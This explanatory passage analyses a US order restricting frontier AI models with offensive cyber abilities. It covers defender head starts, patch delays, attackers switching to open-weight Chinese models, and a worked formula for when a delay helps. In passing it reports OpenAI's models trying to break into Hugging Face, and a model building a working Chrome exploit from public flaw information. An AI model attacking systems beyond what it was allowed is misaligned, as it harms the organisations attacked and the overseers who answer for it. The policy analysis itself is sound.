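AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Project Glasswing also aimed to give defenders this head start. Several months is long enough to search a browser or an operating system thoroughly, and attackers cannot later use any serious flaw that the maker repairs in that time.

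Defenders need this head start because an intruder may need only one way in. Suppose a hospital runs 50 programs, each with an independent 2% chance of containing a flaw that would let an attacker into the network. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If the makers repair half of these flaws, the chance for each program falls to 1%, but the hospital's risk falls only to about 40%. If both sides received a powerful new model on the same day, the attacker could succeed while the defenders were still repairing flaws.

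Repairs also take time to reach users, and that delay has become more dangerous. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and one other known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40. A hospital that updates its browsers once a month would be open to this kind of attack for weeks.

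Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to find and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Many organizations will not manage that soon. Keeping exploit-building models away from attackers for a few more months would protect slow organizations as well as fast ones, but only if the slow ones use the time to catch up.

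Slow patching also weakens the argument for giving defenders a head start. Every patch Glasswing's members publish shows attackers where the flaw was. If defenders find thousands of flaws at once, an organization that cannot keep up with the patches may temporarily be in more danger than if nobody had found them.

### Attackers and customers who switch

Opponents of the order argue that it takes tools from defenders immediately, while determined attackers switch to other models. Moussouris wrote that adversaries continued with GPT-5.5 and other capable models during the suspension. She did not identify any who had, but switching would have been easy. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivaled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working through tasks on its own and cost about half as much to run.

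Defenders can also switch models. When OpenAI's models tried to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, according to The Decoder. But a bank, unlike a criminal, has a compliance department that may need weeks to approve a new supplier and may forbid Chinese models altogether. National Law Review warns that companies subject to US export rules can violate those rules by how they use a Chinese model.

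Foreign customers have a further reason to look for other suppliers. According to National Law Review, French President Emmanuel Macron warned at a G7 summit lunch in June, attended by Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, that Washington's power to cut off access overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models.

Lawfare dates the release of GLM-5.2 to the day after the order and describes it as the market's reply. Z.ai promoted the model as one that any company could download and run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The order may have drawn more attention to these models, but it cannot have been the reason for making them, because developers can't train and release a model like GLM-5.2 in a day.

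Chinese models were already popular before June. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 they accounted for about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. OpenRouter's customers choose their models freely, so they probably switch more readily than a ministry or a large bank. Neither this figure nor Macron's warning shows how many customers left American suppliers because of the order.

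A country that wants to depend on neither the United States nor China has few good options. According to National Law Review, those two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the French company Mistral is the only developer elsewhere that observers consistently place near the frontier. Many national AI projects start from an American or Chinese open model. For a foreign utility worried about another sudden order, the most practical protection is to download a model's weights, which the developer cannot take back, even though that model may be less helpful than Mythos 5.

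Such switching would also weaken later US restrictions. If the German utility and the Brazilian bank have moved to Chinese weights, a new letter from BIS to an American developer would not affect them, and no American company could monitor those models for misuse. Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open models let developers in every region build on one another's work.

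Republicans were not united behind the order. David Sacks defended it, but two House Republicans joined Democrats in asking Lutnick to justify it and to say whether open-weight models had the same capability. If they did, the order was holding back an American company without keeping the capability from China.

### When a delay helps

Three quantities largely determine whether defenders gain from a delay: how long attackers must wait for a substitute, how quickly defenders find flaws in the meantime, and how long a repair takes to reach users. A simple estimate combines them:

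Flaws repaired in time = flaws found per month × (months until a substitute − months for a repair to reach users)

The table applies this to invented numbers, for flaws that only the restricted model can find.

| Situation | Months until a substitute | Flaws found per month | Months for a repair to reach users | Flaws repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders keep access and users update fairly quickly | 6 | 100 | 2 | 400 |
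| Users update slowly | 6 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| A substitute arrives early | 3 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| Defenders lose access too | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If repairs take longer to reach users than attackers take to find a substitute, nobody is protected in time. The calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous, but a real assessment would give more weight to a flaw in a payment system than to one in a game. The calculation also leaves out the attacks that a delay prevents directly. If attackers were about to use the model for a serious attack, preventing it could justify a short restriction even in the last row.

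Restrictions are easiest to justify for an ability like the one the Astra models showed on Zero Energy, if no open model comes close and selected defenders can keep using it. Project Glasswing roughly fits that description. For tasks like finding flaws in ordinary web applications, restrictions are hardest to justify because open models already do well and many small organizations need help.

The June order kept both models from defenders for its first two weeks, which resembles the last row of the table. After Lutnick's exemption of June 26, Mythos 5 moved closer to the first row for approved US organizations, but not for allied ones. Fable 5 stayed offline. If its classifiers worked as well as Anthropic claims, leaving the model on sale would have let far more people repair software without giving attackers much more than they already had. But if a serious jailbreak existed, some attackers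 could have used the model's offensive capabilities immediately.

A restriction also becomes less useful over time. Once an open model can do the same work, withholding the closed one still hinders defenders but no longer keeps that capability from attackers. BIS could therefore set a date to review each restriction, perhaps after three months, and compare the restricted model with the best open one on the tasks that caused concern. Lutnick's letter did not include a review date.
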